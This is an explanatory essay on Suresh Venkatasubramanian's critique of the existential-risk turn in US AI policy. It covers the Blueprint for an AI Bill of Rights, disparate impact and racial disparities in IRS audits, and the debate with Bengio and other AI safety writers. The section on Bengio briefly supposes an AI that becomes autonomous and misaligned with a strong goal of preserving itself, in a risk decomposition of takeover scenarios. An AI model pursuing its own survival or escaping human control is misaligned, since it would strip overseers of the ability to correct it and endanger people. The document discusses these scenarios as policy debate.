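# Suresh Venkatasubramanian's critique of the existential-risk turn in US AI policy

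## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the arrival of extinction risk in Washington

Suresh Venkatasubramanian is a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document of October 2022 that sets out five protections for people affected by automated systems. Within six months, a different worry had reached US politics, that AI might escape human control or even wipe out humanity. From early 2023, in Senate testimony, interviews and comments to the press, Venkatasubramanian argued that such talk was drawing policy away from systems that were already hurting people. The AI safety community (researchers, funders and organisations mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI) gives the larger danger far more weight than he does. One factual question in the dispute is whether US policymakers did less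 about present harms because they had begun to worry about extinction.

### From geometry to disparate impact

Venkatasubramanian started out in computational geometry, the study of algorithms for shapes and spaces. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on matching geometric shapes for drug design, worked at AT&T Labs, and joined the University of Utah in 2007. He called his earlier self "a very unwoke computer scientist" in Emerson Collective's 2023 podcast series *Technically Optimistic*. His work in geometry led him to machine learning, which treats data as points in spaces of many dimensions. Once he had tenure, he wanted a new problem, and he asked himself what people would need to know in a world where AI controlled everything they did. He decided they would want to know whether the systems were working for them.

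He credits the next step to a dinner after a talk he gave at Haverford College, where a sociologist told him about *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the case behind the legal doctrine of disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects, even if nobody intended it to.

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1971, concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four operating departments. It then dropped that policy but required a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside Labor. Existing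 workers without a diploma could later transfer by passing two tests instead.

The same rules had different results for white and Black people. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. For the tests, the Court cited a finding from a separate case by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. In that case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power gave for transfers.

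The appeals court found no intent to discriminate and therefore no violation. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the employer has to show that a requirement relates to the job. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions. Burger added that Congress had not promised anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that a test that reasonably measures ability to do the work is still lawful.

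Disparate impact is a natural idea for a computer scientist to take up, because an algorithm has no intent for a court to examine, but anyone with the data can count its outcomes. Venkatasubramanian's first paper on the subject, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), written with Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler, John Moeller and Carlos Scheidegger, turned the idea into a problem about data. The problem is to determine whether one can guarantee that no algorithm making predictions from a given data set will produce a disparate impact and, if not, how to alter the data so that the guarantee holds. Because this approach judges outcomes rather than the algorithm's inner workings, a company could keep its software secret and still be checked.

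His own teaching example, from the podcast, shows the simplest measurement. An employer hires 20% of the men who apply for a job and 5% of the women. Divide the lower rate by the higher:

5% ÷ 20% = 0.25

Equal treatment in this sense would give a ratio of 1, far above the 0.25 in the example. The diploma figures in *Griggs* give a ratio of about 0.35, and the test figures about 0.10. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) describes the rule as an initial screening tool. With 100 applicants of each sex, the employer in the example would have to hire 16 women instead of 5 to reach 0.8.

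Venkatasubramanian describes such a disparity as "the first sign of evidence that there could be a problem", and further legal stages follow before a finding of discrimination. For example, fewer women than men will pass a firefighters' test that involves lifting a heavy object overhead, but the test may be entirely reasonable because firefighters have to lift things. A different measurement, such as whether the algorithm makes mistakes at the same rate for men and women, could also give a different answer about the same employer.

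*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) goes further from the legal side, criticising computer scientists for treating the four-fifths ratio as if it were the legal finding. A plaintiff also needs a suitable comparison population, a proper statistical test and a causal link, and even then the employer can offer a defence. The objection has some force against the 2014 paper, which adopted a generalised version of the rule as its definition of disparate impact, although it also noted that disparate impact is not in itself illegal and that business necessity can excuse it. The ratio can also affect how employers choose assessments. According to *Facets of Disparate Impact*, some have discarded assessments that failed it, whether or not the assessments were objective, to avoid investigation.

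### The Blueprint

Venkatasubramanian worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, from May 2021 to August 2022. IAPP's *Catching up with the co-author of the White House Blueprint* gives his title as Assistant Director for Science and Justice. He was one of a team that worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The project became public in October 2021, when OSTP's leaders, Lander and Nelson (2021), published *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. It described hiring tools that reject qualified women, facial recognition that leads to wrongful arrests and a health care algorithm that kept Black patients from kidney transplants. OSTP then spent a year consulting companies, campaigners, federal agencies and a group of high school students.

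OSTP released the result on 4 October 2022. The five principles are these:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before deployment, keep monitoring it, and be ready to withdraw it or never deploy it at all.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers and users of a system should look for unjustified differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, age, disability and other legally protected categories, both before launch and afterwards.
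- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data its context strictly requires, and people should have a say over how others use data about them.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put errors right.

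The discrimination principle follows *Griggs* in counting impact as well as treatment, and the word "unjustified" allows for tests like the firefighter's lifting test. Venkatasubramanian put the whole list more bluntly in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an interview with Hendrix (2022). He said technology should work, it should not discriminate or gather data for no good reason, people should be able to see it and hold it to account, and there should be human backup because it will fail. He was a little surprised that anyone had to say this.

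Despite its title, the Blueprint unusually defines its scope by a system's potential effects, without depending on a definition of AI. Under OSTP's two-part test, the principles apply to (1) automated systems that (2) have the potential to meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Rights include privacy, voting and freedom from discrimination. Opportunities include education, housing, credit and employment, and critical services include healthcare and government benefits. In Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), Venkatasubramanian said that an Excel spreadsheet producing a score that keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same thing.

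As a computer scientist, Venkatasubramanian had reasons to avoid defining AI. The label has gone in and out of fashion, and researchers once preferred to say that they worked on computer vision or machine learning because "AI" sounded disreputable. It is also easy to manipulate. He told Hendrix that vendors call logistic regression, a standard statistical method, AI when they want to sell it, while agencies that would rather not discuss it say it isn't AI. Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow interviewed alongside him, said that lenders and property appraisers often use quite simple models with enormous consequences. A rule written around the most advanced technology would miss these models. Venkatasubramanian conceded that the two-part test confuses people who want a list of good and bad technologies.

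Most of the document's 73 pages are a technical companion, OSTP's *From Principles to Practice*. For each principle, it gives examples of harm to explain why the protection matters, then describes what people should expect of an automated system and how laws, policies and technical methods can put the principle into practice. Venkatasubramanian wanted engineers to be able to use it as a literal blueprint for writing code.

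OSTP's *About this Document* describes the Blueprint as a non-binding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no legally enforceable rights. The Blueprint also leaves lawful police, national security and intelligence activities untouched. That is a large exception for a document written partly in response to wrongful arrests, and Engler called the law enforcement gap "enormous and somewhat disconcerting". He broadly supported the approach, but thought that calling a large advisory document a bill of rights was probably a communication mistake.

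Venkatasubramanian did not dispute that the Blueprint was unenforceable. "We don't make laws," he told Hendrix, adding that OSTP staff could not even speak to regulators without lawyers in the room. In the next episode of *Technically Optimistic*, he explained that the office could have produced at most an executive order, which a later administration could overturn. He also doubted that holding out for a statute would have produced anything. So the team wrote the text for others to borrow. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) told policymakers in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the post announcing the release, that they could codify the measures into law, and Venkatasubramanian hoped above all that state legislators would. By 2023 he thought this was beginning to happen in state bills and agency guidelines. A non-binding text needs lawmakers to adopt it, so its influence depends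 a good deal on what else is competing for their attention.

### Extinction risk reaches Washington

In the AI debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) traces one public warning to 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". In the spring of 2023, more people began to give such warnings, and they reached a different audience.

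In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological dangers, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments". "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" it asked. (Venkatasubramanian gave Senate testimony with a very different emphasis the same month.)

On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Much of his testimony concerned more immediate issues, such as jobs and election disinformation. But when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", safety standards that included tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent auditors to check the results.

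Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of prominent people: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

In June the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a framework for AI legislation. But some senators were reluctant to talk about extinction, according to Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who was briefing policymakers on AI dangers that spring. He complained in *Technically Optimistic* that he had given senators quotations in which the heads of AI companies themselves spoke of existential risk, and that the senators did not raise them because they feared it would sound like science fiction.

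### Two triggers for regulation

Unlike Altman's licensing plan, the Blueprint takes a rights-based approach to regulation, which covers any system that affects people's rights, opportunities or access to services, whatever the technology. Altman's plan is a form of frontier regulation, which aims to prevent catastrophic harm and applies when a model passes some threshold of capability or of the computing power used to train it. Frontier regulation mainly targets frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

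The spreadsheet that keeps a defendant in jail is a central case for a rights-based rule, but a frontier rule would never cover it because it falls below any capability threshold. A frontier regulator would want to inspect a very powerful model while it was still in training, before anyone had used it to make decisions about people. A test based on effects on people has little to assess until someone puts the model to use.

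The two kinds of rules would also differ in whom they cover and what evidence they use. Rights-based rules apply to employers, lenders, landlords, hospitals and public agencies, along with the firms that sell them software. Frontier rules apply to a handful of developers, and Altman told the senators that there was some benefit in having few companies to watch closely at the leading edge. An employer's hiring rates can be counted, as they were in *Griggs*, and a regulator can act on harm that has already happened. A frontier rule has to rest on tests and forecasts because regulators cannot act after an extinction.

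The two kinds of rule can coexist. If a company used a frontier model to screen job applicants, both could apply, but a rejected applicant could not tell from the model's licence whether the screening was fair.

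## Venkatasubramanian's case against putting existential risk first

Venkatasubramanian began his case against the extinction warnings when he testified at a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI on 8 March 2023, two months before Altman appeared in the Senate. He developed it in an interview later that month and in comments to Politico in October.

### The Senate hearing

In his written statement, *The Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee Hearing on AI*, Venkatasubramanian (2023) began with decisions about people that software already shaped, including those on bail, parole, hiring, mortgages, medical care and investigations of child neglect. He then described how such systems fail. Cameras in delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses. An algorithm for deploying police kept sending officers to the neighbourhoods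 they already visited, because it learned from earlier arrests.

He turned to catastrophe only after these examples, and gave it part of one sentence. He wrote that AI systems are not magic, nor are they, "as some would have us believe", about to cause "the downfall of humanity". He left out the clause about humanity's downfall when he spoke. In the transcript, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he went straight from saying that AI is not magic to saying that it needs guardrails, just as drugs, cars and planes do.

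He also told the senators that nobody fully understands the technology. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line. In machine learning, a program processes large amounts of data to produce a second program, which does the job, so he called these systems "algorithms for making algorithms". As a result, he wrote, "we don't actually know for sure whether and how these algorithms work". When the chairman, Senator Gary Peters, asked why this mattered, Venkatasubramanian gave the example of software that reads tissue scans. It could miss a cancer or send a healthy person for harmful treatment, and nobody would be able to tell that it had failed.

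AI safety researchers also start from the premise that people don't know how these systems work. Venkatasubramanian infers that a system should be tested before it is used on people, while the researchers infer that developers can't rule out dangerous abilities or aims. The premise also gives him less reason for confidence, since people who don't know how a system works can't be sure what its successors will never do. He could fairly reply that ignorance is not evidence of a coming takeover, and that anyone who predicts one has to supply the evidence.

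Peters raised the subject himself with his last question, about the risks and likelihood of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-like AI. "AGI does not keep me up at night," Venkatasubramanian answered. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine-learning system, and to him it would be the same problem if "some fancy AGI" made the error. He was betting that more powerful systems would do the same kinds of harm, so rules written for present systems could adjust as the technology improved. "The new tech is like the old tech, just supercharged," he said. (Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, told Peters that he did not know.)

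The bet is reasonable when a court or company replaces a weak system with a powerful one. It does not cover a system that escapes its operators' control, which is what the extinction warnings are about.

### Six measures for Congress

Venkatasubramanian asked Congress to write six ideas into law:

- Rigorous, independent testing of automated systems for safety, effectiveness, discrimination and other effects, both before deployment and throughout use.
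- Clear governance frameworks for any AI that affects people, including who is responsible for overseeing it.
- A clear account of the harms and risks in the setting where the system will operate, with concrete plans to reduce them.
- Openness about when an algorithm is in use and why it produced each individual decision.
- Human alternatives wherever reasonable, and a way to get help from a person when the system fails.
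- Mandatory, clear reporting on all of the above.

Most of the written list comes from the Blueprint. It omits the Blueprint's data privacy principle, but Venkatasubramanian included that in his spoken remarks. He wanted the law to bind private companies as well as government. Nothing on the list depends on how capable a system is.

The fifth measure drew on a recent case. People applying for government benefits had to prove their identity through a private company's system, which relied partly on facial recognition. The system often failed, especially for people with darker skin, and those it failed waited on hold for hours to reach a human operator.

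Under questioning, he described how a federal agency should buy AI. It would consult the people affected, specify a single task, see test results before paying, and let the vendor have people's data only under tight controls. Once the system was running, agency experts in the subject would supervise it and regularly re-evaluate it. He suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, police private companies, and that the White House budget office and the National AI Initiative Office supervise government uses.

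He thought no amount of supervision would help with some products. When Peters asked about software that infers emotions from people's faces, Venkatasubramanian said that no science supported it and that most of the claims were "completely bogus". He gave a similar answer when Senator Maggie Hassan asked about workers, blaming displacement on vendors who promise too much and arguing that properly governed AI would create a need for more human supervisors.

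His centre at Brown was also tracking state regulation. That month it published an article on Colorado's efforts to prevent algorithmic discrimination in life insurance.

### The tax audits

In the written statement, Venkatasubramanian said that an automated system had caused the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to audit Black taxpayers more often than others "for no apparent reason". He used the example again later that month, telling the technology news site VentureBeat that Black taxpayers were "being audited at three times the rates of white taxpayers".

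The research behind this is by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, who examined about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014, along with 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. They then measured the gap in two ways. One method divides each return between the groups according to that probability, so a taxpayer with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. It gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else:

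1.24% ÷ 0.43% ≈ 2.9

The other method fits a straight line relating the chance of an audit to the probability of being Black, and comparing the two ends of the line gives a ratio of 4.7. North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their own race, indicated that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it. The true ratio should therefore lie between 2.9 and 4.7. "Three times" is near the bottom of that range, and it compares Black taxpayers with all non-Black taxpayers, not only white ones.

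Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others.

An IRS program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. It flags returns using rules and risk scores, drawing on records such as child custody decisions, and no human examiner reviews its selections. It does not use race. According to *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, an account of the research from Stanford's SIEPR, most of the disparity came from audits by mail, which are simpler than audits in person.

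The IRS designed the program to find people who claim too much in credits rather than those who underpay the most tax. To see whether this mattered, Elzayn and colleagues built their own selection models from returns that the IRS had audited at random, and changed only the target, keeping the number of audits the same.

| How the IRS would choose EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
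|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The model designed to detect overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real disparity, and the model designed to detect all unpaid tax reversed it. The two models flagged different mistakes. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not qualify (an estimated 27% of returns, against 16% for other claimants). The researchers suggest this is partly because the rules fit unmarried households badly. The people hiding the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Auditing them would recover more tax, but an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 to audit, compared with about $23 for any other EITC return.

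The disparity arose because officials had chosen to look for one kind of error, and that choice fell more heavily on Black taxpayers even though the program did not use race. This strengthens Venkatasubramanian's example, since it shows a large harm from a fairly ordinary system that people could change by giving it a different target. It also exposes a difficulty with the first of his six measures, because the IRS had no data on race and so could not simply test its program for racial disparity. Elzayn and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, had to devise a new statistical method to do so.

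### The chemistry tweet

On 26 March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. According to Gizmodo (2023), he added that nobody had programmed it to do so, and wrote, "It decided to teach itself" and "Something is coming. We aren't ready." AI researchers objected immediately. VentureBeat called Venkatasubramanian, who by then was making broader and much angrier arguments than he had made to the Senate.

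Venkatasubramanian responded to Murphy's warning by telling VentureBeat, "Something is already here and we haven't been ready for it." He said policymakers should deal with the harms they could see before worrying about a takeover by generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The practical case for this order is that a regulator can try a remedy for the audits and check whether it worked, which nobody can do for a takeover that has never happened. But if documented harms always come first, policymakers will leave an unprecedented danger until last, however large it might be.

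Venkatasubramanian complained that talk of sentience misdirects lawmakers. A senator who believes that a chatbot decided to learn chemistry will ask how to stop the chatbot, when it would be more useful to ask who released it, what they tested and who answers for its mistakes. He thought the fear of a sentient AI "that doesn't exist" was letting people ignore the problems of existing AI. The tax audits, he said, were "not a sentient AI problem" but a problem with automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people.

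Murphy was partly right by Venkatasubramanian's own account of machine learning, in which nobody programs the final skill by hand, but the word "decided" was a mistake. Venkatasubramanian put some of the blame for such mistakes on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He said it was deceptive for ChatGPT to show three dots, as if someone were thinking, and to display words one at a time, as if someone were typing. Language models do produce text piece by piece, though, so the typing is not entirely for show. These points count against Murphy's wording more than against extinction warnings in general, because a system could be dangerous without being conscious.

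He used the example of a suicide hotline to explain what he wanted instead. Some people were claiming that ChatGPT would staff one, and he expected callers to get hurt. "We can wait till then," he said, or the government could put strict rules on any system that does this job. As with the Blueprint's test, lawmakers would not have to rewrite such a rule for each new product.

Venkatasubramanian does not object to preventing harms that have not yet happened, since the hotline example was hypothetical and he wanted to act before anyone was hurt. He accepts forecasts that follow closely from known facts, such as that chatbots give false answers and that people who call a suicide hotline are vulnerable. A forecast of human extinction requires many more steps of reasoning, and he does not think anyone has supplied them.

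Finally, he thought somebody was organising the alarm. He called it "disinformation" and "an organized campaign of fear-mongering", meant to distract from the real problems. As evidence he cited demonstrations of deepfakes in Washington and San Francisco, and opinion articles about sentience, including in the *New York Times*. He described a concerted effort to get this message to the most powerful people in government, but added, "I don't know by who." He also allowed that it might just be a "collective mass freakout".

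The charge of disinformation is the weakest of his arguments. Disinformation normally means deliberate falsehood, and demonstrations and articles show at most that some people coordinated their efforts to persuade. Those people could have believed everything they said. Venkatasubramanian himself considered Murphy "genuinely concerned" and caught in a trap laid by others.

Venkatasubramanian welcomed the public's fear of AI. He said ChatGPT had brought "a new democratization of fear", so that the whole country now shared the fear that people like him had felt for a decade. He also thought that the more thoughtful people in government were still heading in a good direction.

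### One shot with Congress

By October 2023 Venkatasubramanian could name the funder Open Philanthropy as at least part of the network he suspected. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Venkatasubramanian compared this with the influence that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had built in Washington. He called it the "same playbook" of placing people around the city with suitable funding, and said lawmakers might end up adopting policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest. "It's all kind of hidden," he said, although in March he had called the campaign overt.

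He also suggested that if the government limited who could work on "risky" AI, today's leading companies would start with an advantage, and he saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models". He summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Bordelon that it was misguided to think money motivated the funder or the groups it supported. Disclosure would be a sensible remedy for hidden funding whatever the motives, but a senator could not learn from it whether the warnings were true.

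Venkatasubramanian's criticism had become more precise. He still called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction", but he also asked what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone was. These are fair questions to ask someone who wants a law, and good answers could in principle change his mind.

He also argued that Congress could not simply work on both kinds of danger. A RAND spokesperson had told Politico that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Venkatasubramanian replied that Congress has a very short attention span for technology. "There's a sense that we get one shot," he said, after which lawmakers would move on. His case depends on this premise, because if Congress can pass several AI laws over several years, it can address documented harms first without neglecting the rest. If it will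 pass only one, provisions on extinction would displace provisions on hiring or policing.

### Later statements

In 2024 Venkatasubramanian joined Rishi Bommasani and 15 others in writing *A path for science- and evidence-based AI policy*. A group of 20, again including him, published a longer version in July 2025. They separated risks that already cause harm, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from those with only partial evidence, such as large effects on jobs, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. They wrote that evidence for the second set was possibly increasing and that governments should help gather more. They asked policymakers to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, monitor harms after deployment and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also warned that the tobacco industry had once used demands for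 better evidence to delay regulation.

This text takes loss of control more seriously than Venkatasubramanian did in the VentureBeat interview. But 20 people with different views had to agree on it, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. He had also asked in 2023 how likely loss of control was, so the proposal to gather evidence about it is consistent with his earlier view.

Speaking for himself that same month, he took much the same view as before. In Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI’s opportunities, threats* (2025), he described AI as a tool that extends human ability, like a calculator, and said many fears about it were overblown, including the fear that it would take over the planet. "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us," he said. He also doubted that it could replace workers whose jobs needed creativity or experience, because it gave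 "B-minus / C-plus answers". He was judging the systems of mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

More recently he has presented a Brown University video series with the computer scientist Michael Littman, called *AI: It's Not As Bad As You Think! (But it's Pretty Bad)*. Its first episode is about misinformation. The planned episodes cover biased algorithms, surveillance, lost jobs, energy use and, in "Exterminating Humanity", the difference between Hollywood fantasy and "the existential risks we should actually be concerned about".

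## The AI safety community's answer

Hardly anyone answered Venkatasubramanian by name. After the Politico article appeared, people in the effective altruism movement discussed it online. The movement aims to do the most good with limited resources and has strongly influenced the AI safety community. One commenter quoted Venkatasubramanian's questions about the basis, likelihood and certainty of the extinction claims, and replied that the movement had already written a great deal about each. Others conceded that much of this writing assumed readers already accepted the main premises, and complained that it offered arguments but no data.

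Most other replies address a general argument, which many critics made in 2023, that existential risk is a distraction.

### Matheny's testimony

Jason Matheny of RAND, who testified at the same Senate hearing, offers the most direct contrast with Venkatasubramanian. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) warned of new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation attacks and the design of advanced biological weapons. He did not mention extinction. His examples involve a person or a government using AI as a weapon, so these threats fall somewhere between the harms Venkatasubramanian described and the takeover Venkatasubramanian dismissed.

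Matheny thought governments would find these dangers hard to monitor. Companies outside the national security system build the technology, employ most of the experts, and move faster than agencies. Intelligence officers may also be unable to tell a harmless use from a hostile one, or an accident from an attack.

He proposed eight actions for the Department of Homeland Security and other security agencies. Several were fairly ordinary security work, such as following AI developments in cyber defence exercises, gathering more intelligence on AI developers in adversary states, hiring private experts for short periods, and spending more on defence against engineered pathogens. More unusually, he proposed treating the high-performance computers used for AI as critical infrastructure, and considering whether to track where the hardware goes and how it is used. Venkatasubramanian's six measures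 contain nothing like this, because they concern software that affects people. A frontier regulator would need such tracking to detect that someone was training a very powerful model.

The two lists overlap. Matheny wanted federal agencies to require that the AI they bought have safeguards against accidents and attacks and use methods that protect privacy. He also suggested a regulatory framework that would weigh civil liberties alongside national security and competitiveness. But he proposed nothing specific on discrimination or explanations for individual decisions, so his programme would have done little for the taxpayers the IRS audited. Venkatasubramanian's programme, in turn, would not have provided a way to trace chip shipments.

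### Preparing before the harm

The AI safety community wants to act early mainly because it believes some harms are too large to learn from afterwards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a prominent defender of this view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was a lead signatory of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio admits he used to think that planning for a technology nobody yet understood was a waste of time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He had expected AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks to take 20 to 100 years, but he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years. Because governments adapt slowly, he wanted them to start preparing countermeasures as soon as possible.

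Yoshua Bengio called the charge of speculation dishonest in an interview with Obsolete, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Humanity has never disappeared before, so there are no statistics, and he said we have "no choice but to speculate" about such scenarios. He described regulation as a kind of insurance policy. The word "dishonest" is no fairer than Venkatasubramanian's "disinformation", because a critic can sincerely want better evidence than a scenario.

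Bengio does offer a way to break the question into parts. He asks experts to estimate the probability of four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
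- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will still protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. If someone puts A, B and C at 50% each and D at 90%, the answer is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about 4%. With D at 99%, it drops to about 0.4%, and there is no record of past attacks by superhuman AI to help anyone choose between 90% and 99%.

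Bengio responds to this uncertainty by arguing that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves attention. He also distinguishes unlikely events from uncertain ones. If a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, he argues, people should work on the details before they dismiss it. These are good reasons to investigate the danger and take cheap precautions, but they are less helpful for deciding how much to spend, which is hard to judge without a probability.

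### The distraction argument

Bengio also denies that anyone has to choose between addressing present and future harms. He had worked on the ethics of AI for years before he began to worry about extinction, and he asks whether we should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts.

The comparison works best if present and future harms have a common cause, as droughts and rising seas do. Bengio thinks they often do, because discrimination and loss of control both involve systems whose goals don't match society's values. The tax audits are an awkward fit for this description, because giving the IRS program a different target would not help anyone control a system that didn't follow its instructions.

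In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument formally. They built their version from statements by other critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and from an editorial in *Nature*. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

The argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, companies steer public debate towards future risks, and politicians write laws about future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms AI causes today.

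Swoboda and colleagues mainly dispute the causal claim in the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. Executives have long had influence over policy, and in tobacco and energy they typically used it to play risks down. Whistleblowers at OpenAI also alleged that restrictive agreements kept employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd for a company trying to frighten regulators. A company could still advertise a vague future danger while hiding a specific one, however. Swoboda and colleagues dispute the fourth effect by citing laws that politicians have passed on present harms.

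On the second premise, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about extinction can lead people to consider other risks too. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean up a model's training data, which some accounts of existential risk imply would be ineffective.

These are good answers to the claim that extinction talk must distract. Venkatasubramanian's "one shot" version is narrower. It concerns attention in Congress, which could be close to zero-sum even if public attention isn't. In his FAQ, Bengio took the opposite view of the politics. He thought alarm about extinction was speeding up the whole discussion of AI regulation, and so helping with current harms more than any previous attempt had.

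Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument that resembles Venkatasubramanian's bet that rules for present systems could be extended to cover AGI, although he did not make it in this form. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation, so if we deal with those failings, there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. They add that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Venkatasubramanian had a similar worry about wasting the one chance with Congress.

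### Remedies that serve both aims

Bengio thinks the same laws could largely deal with unfair AI systems and catastrophic ones, because regulation, oversight, audits and tests for potential harm are useful against both. If he is right, the dispute matters less. He also favours licensing and reporting requirements for dangerous technologies.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) make a similar case in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They argue that people concerned with AI ethics or AI safety support many of the same policies, distrust technology companies, and fear that flaws built in now will be hard to reverse. They acknowledge that the two sides disagree about uncontrollable AI. The safety side generally believes it will eventually be possible, while the ethics side generally considers it a negligible risk for the foreseeable future. They also accept that talk of extinction benefits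 AI companies, and they repeat, almost word for word, Venkatasubramanian's line about lawmakers being scared out of their minds.

Venkatasubramanian also calls for independent testing and mandatory reporting, so the two sides agree on some kinds of remedy, but they would want different tests. A test for discrimination compares outcomes for different groups in a particular setting, such as hiring for one job, while a test for catastrophic ability might check whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, and is most useful before release. A model could pass either test and fail the other. A law that required "independent testing" without specifying the tests might therefore satisfy only one side, depending on what the regulator chose to test.

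Liability has a different limit, because nobody could sue developers after an extinction. Having to pay for the damage their systems caused would still give developers a reason to be careful about both hiring software and cyberattacks.

### The case against extinction probabilities

The strongest rejoinder to the safety community comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they take up the questions Venkatasubramanian asked in Politico and examine them in much more detail than he did.

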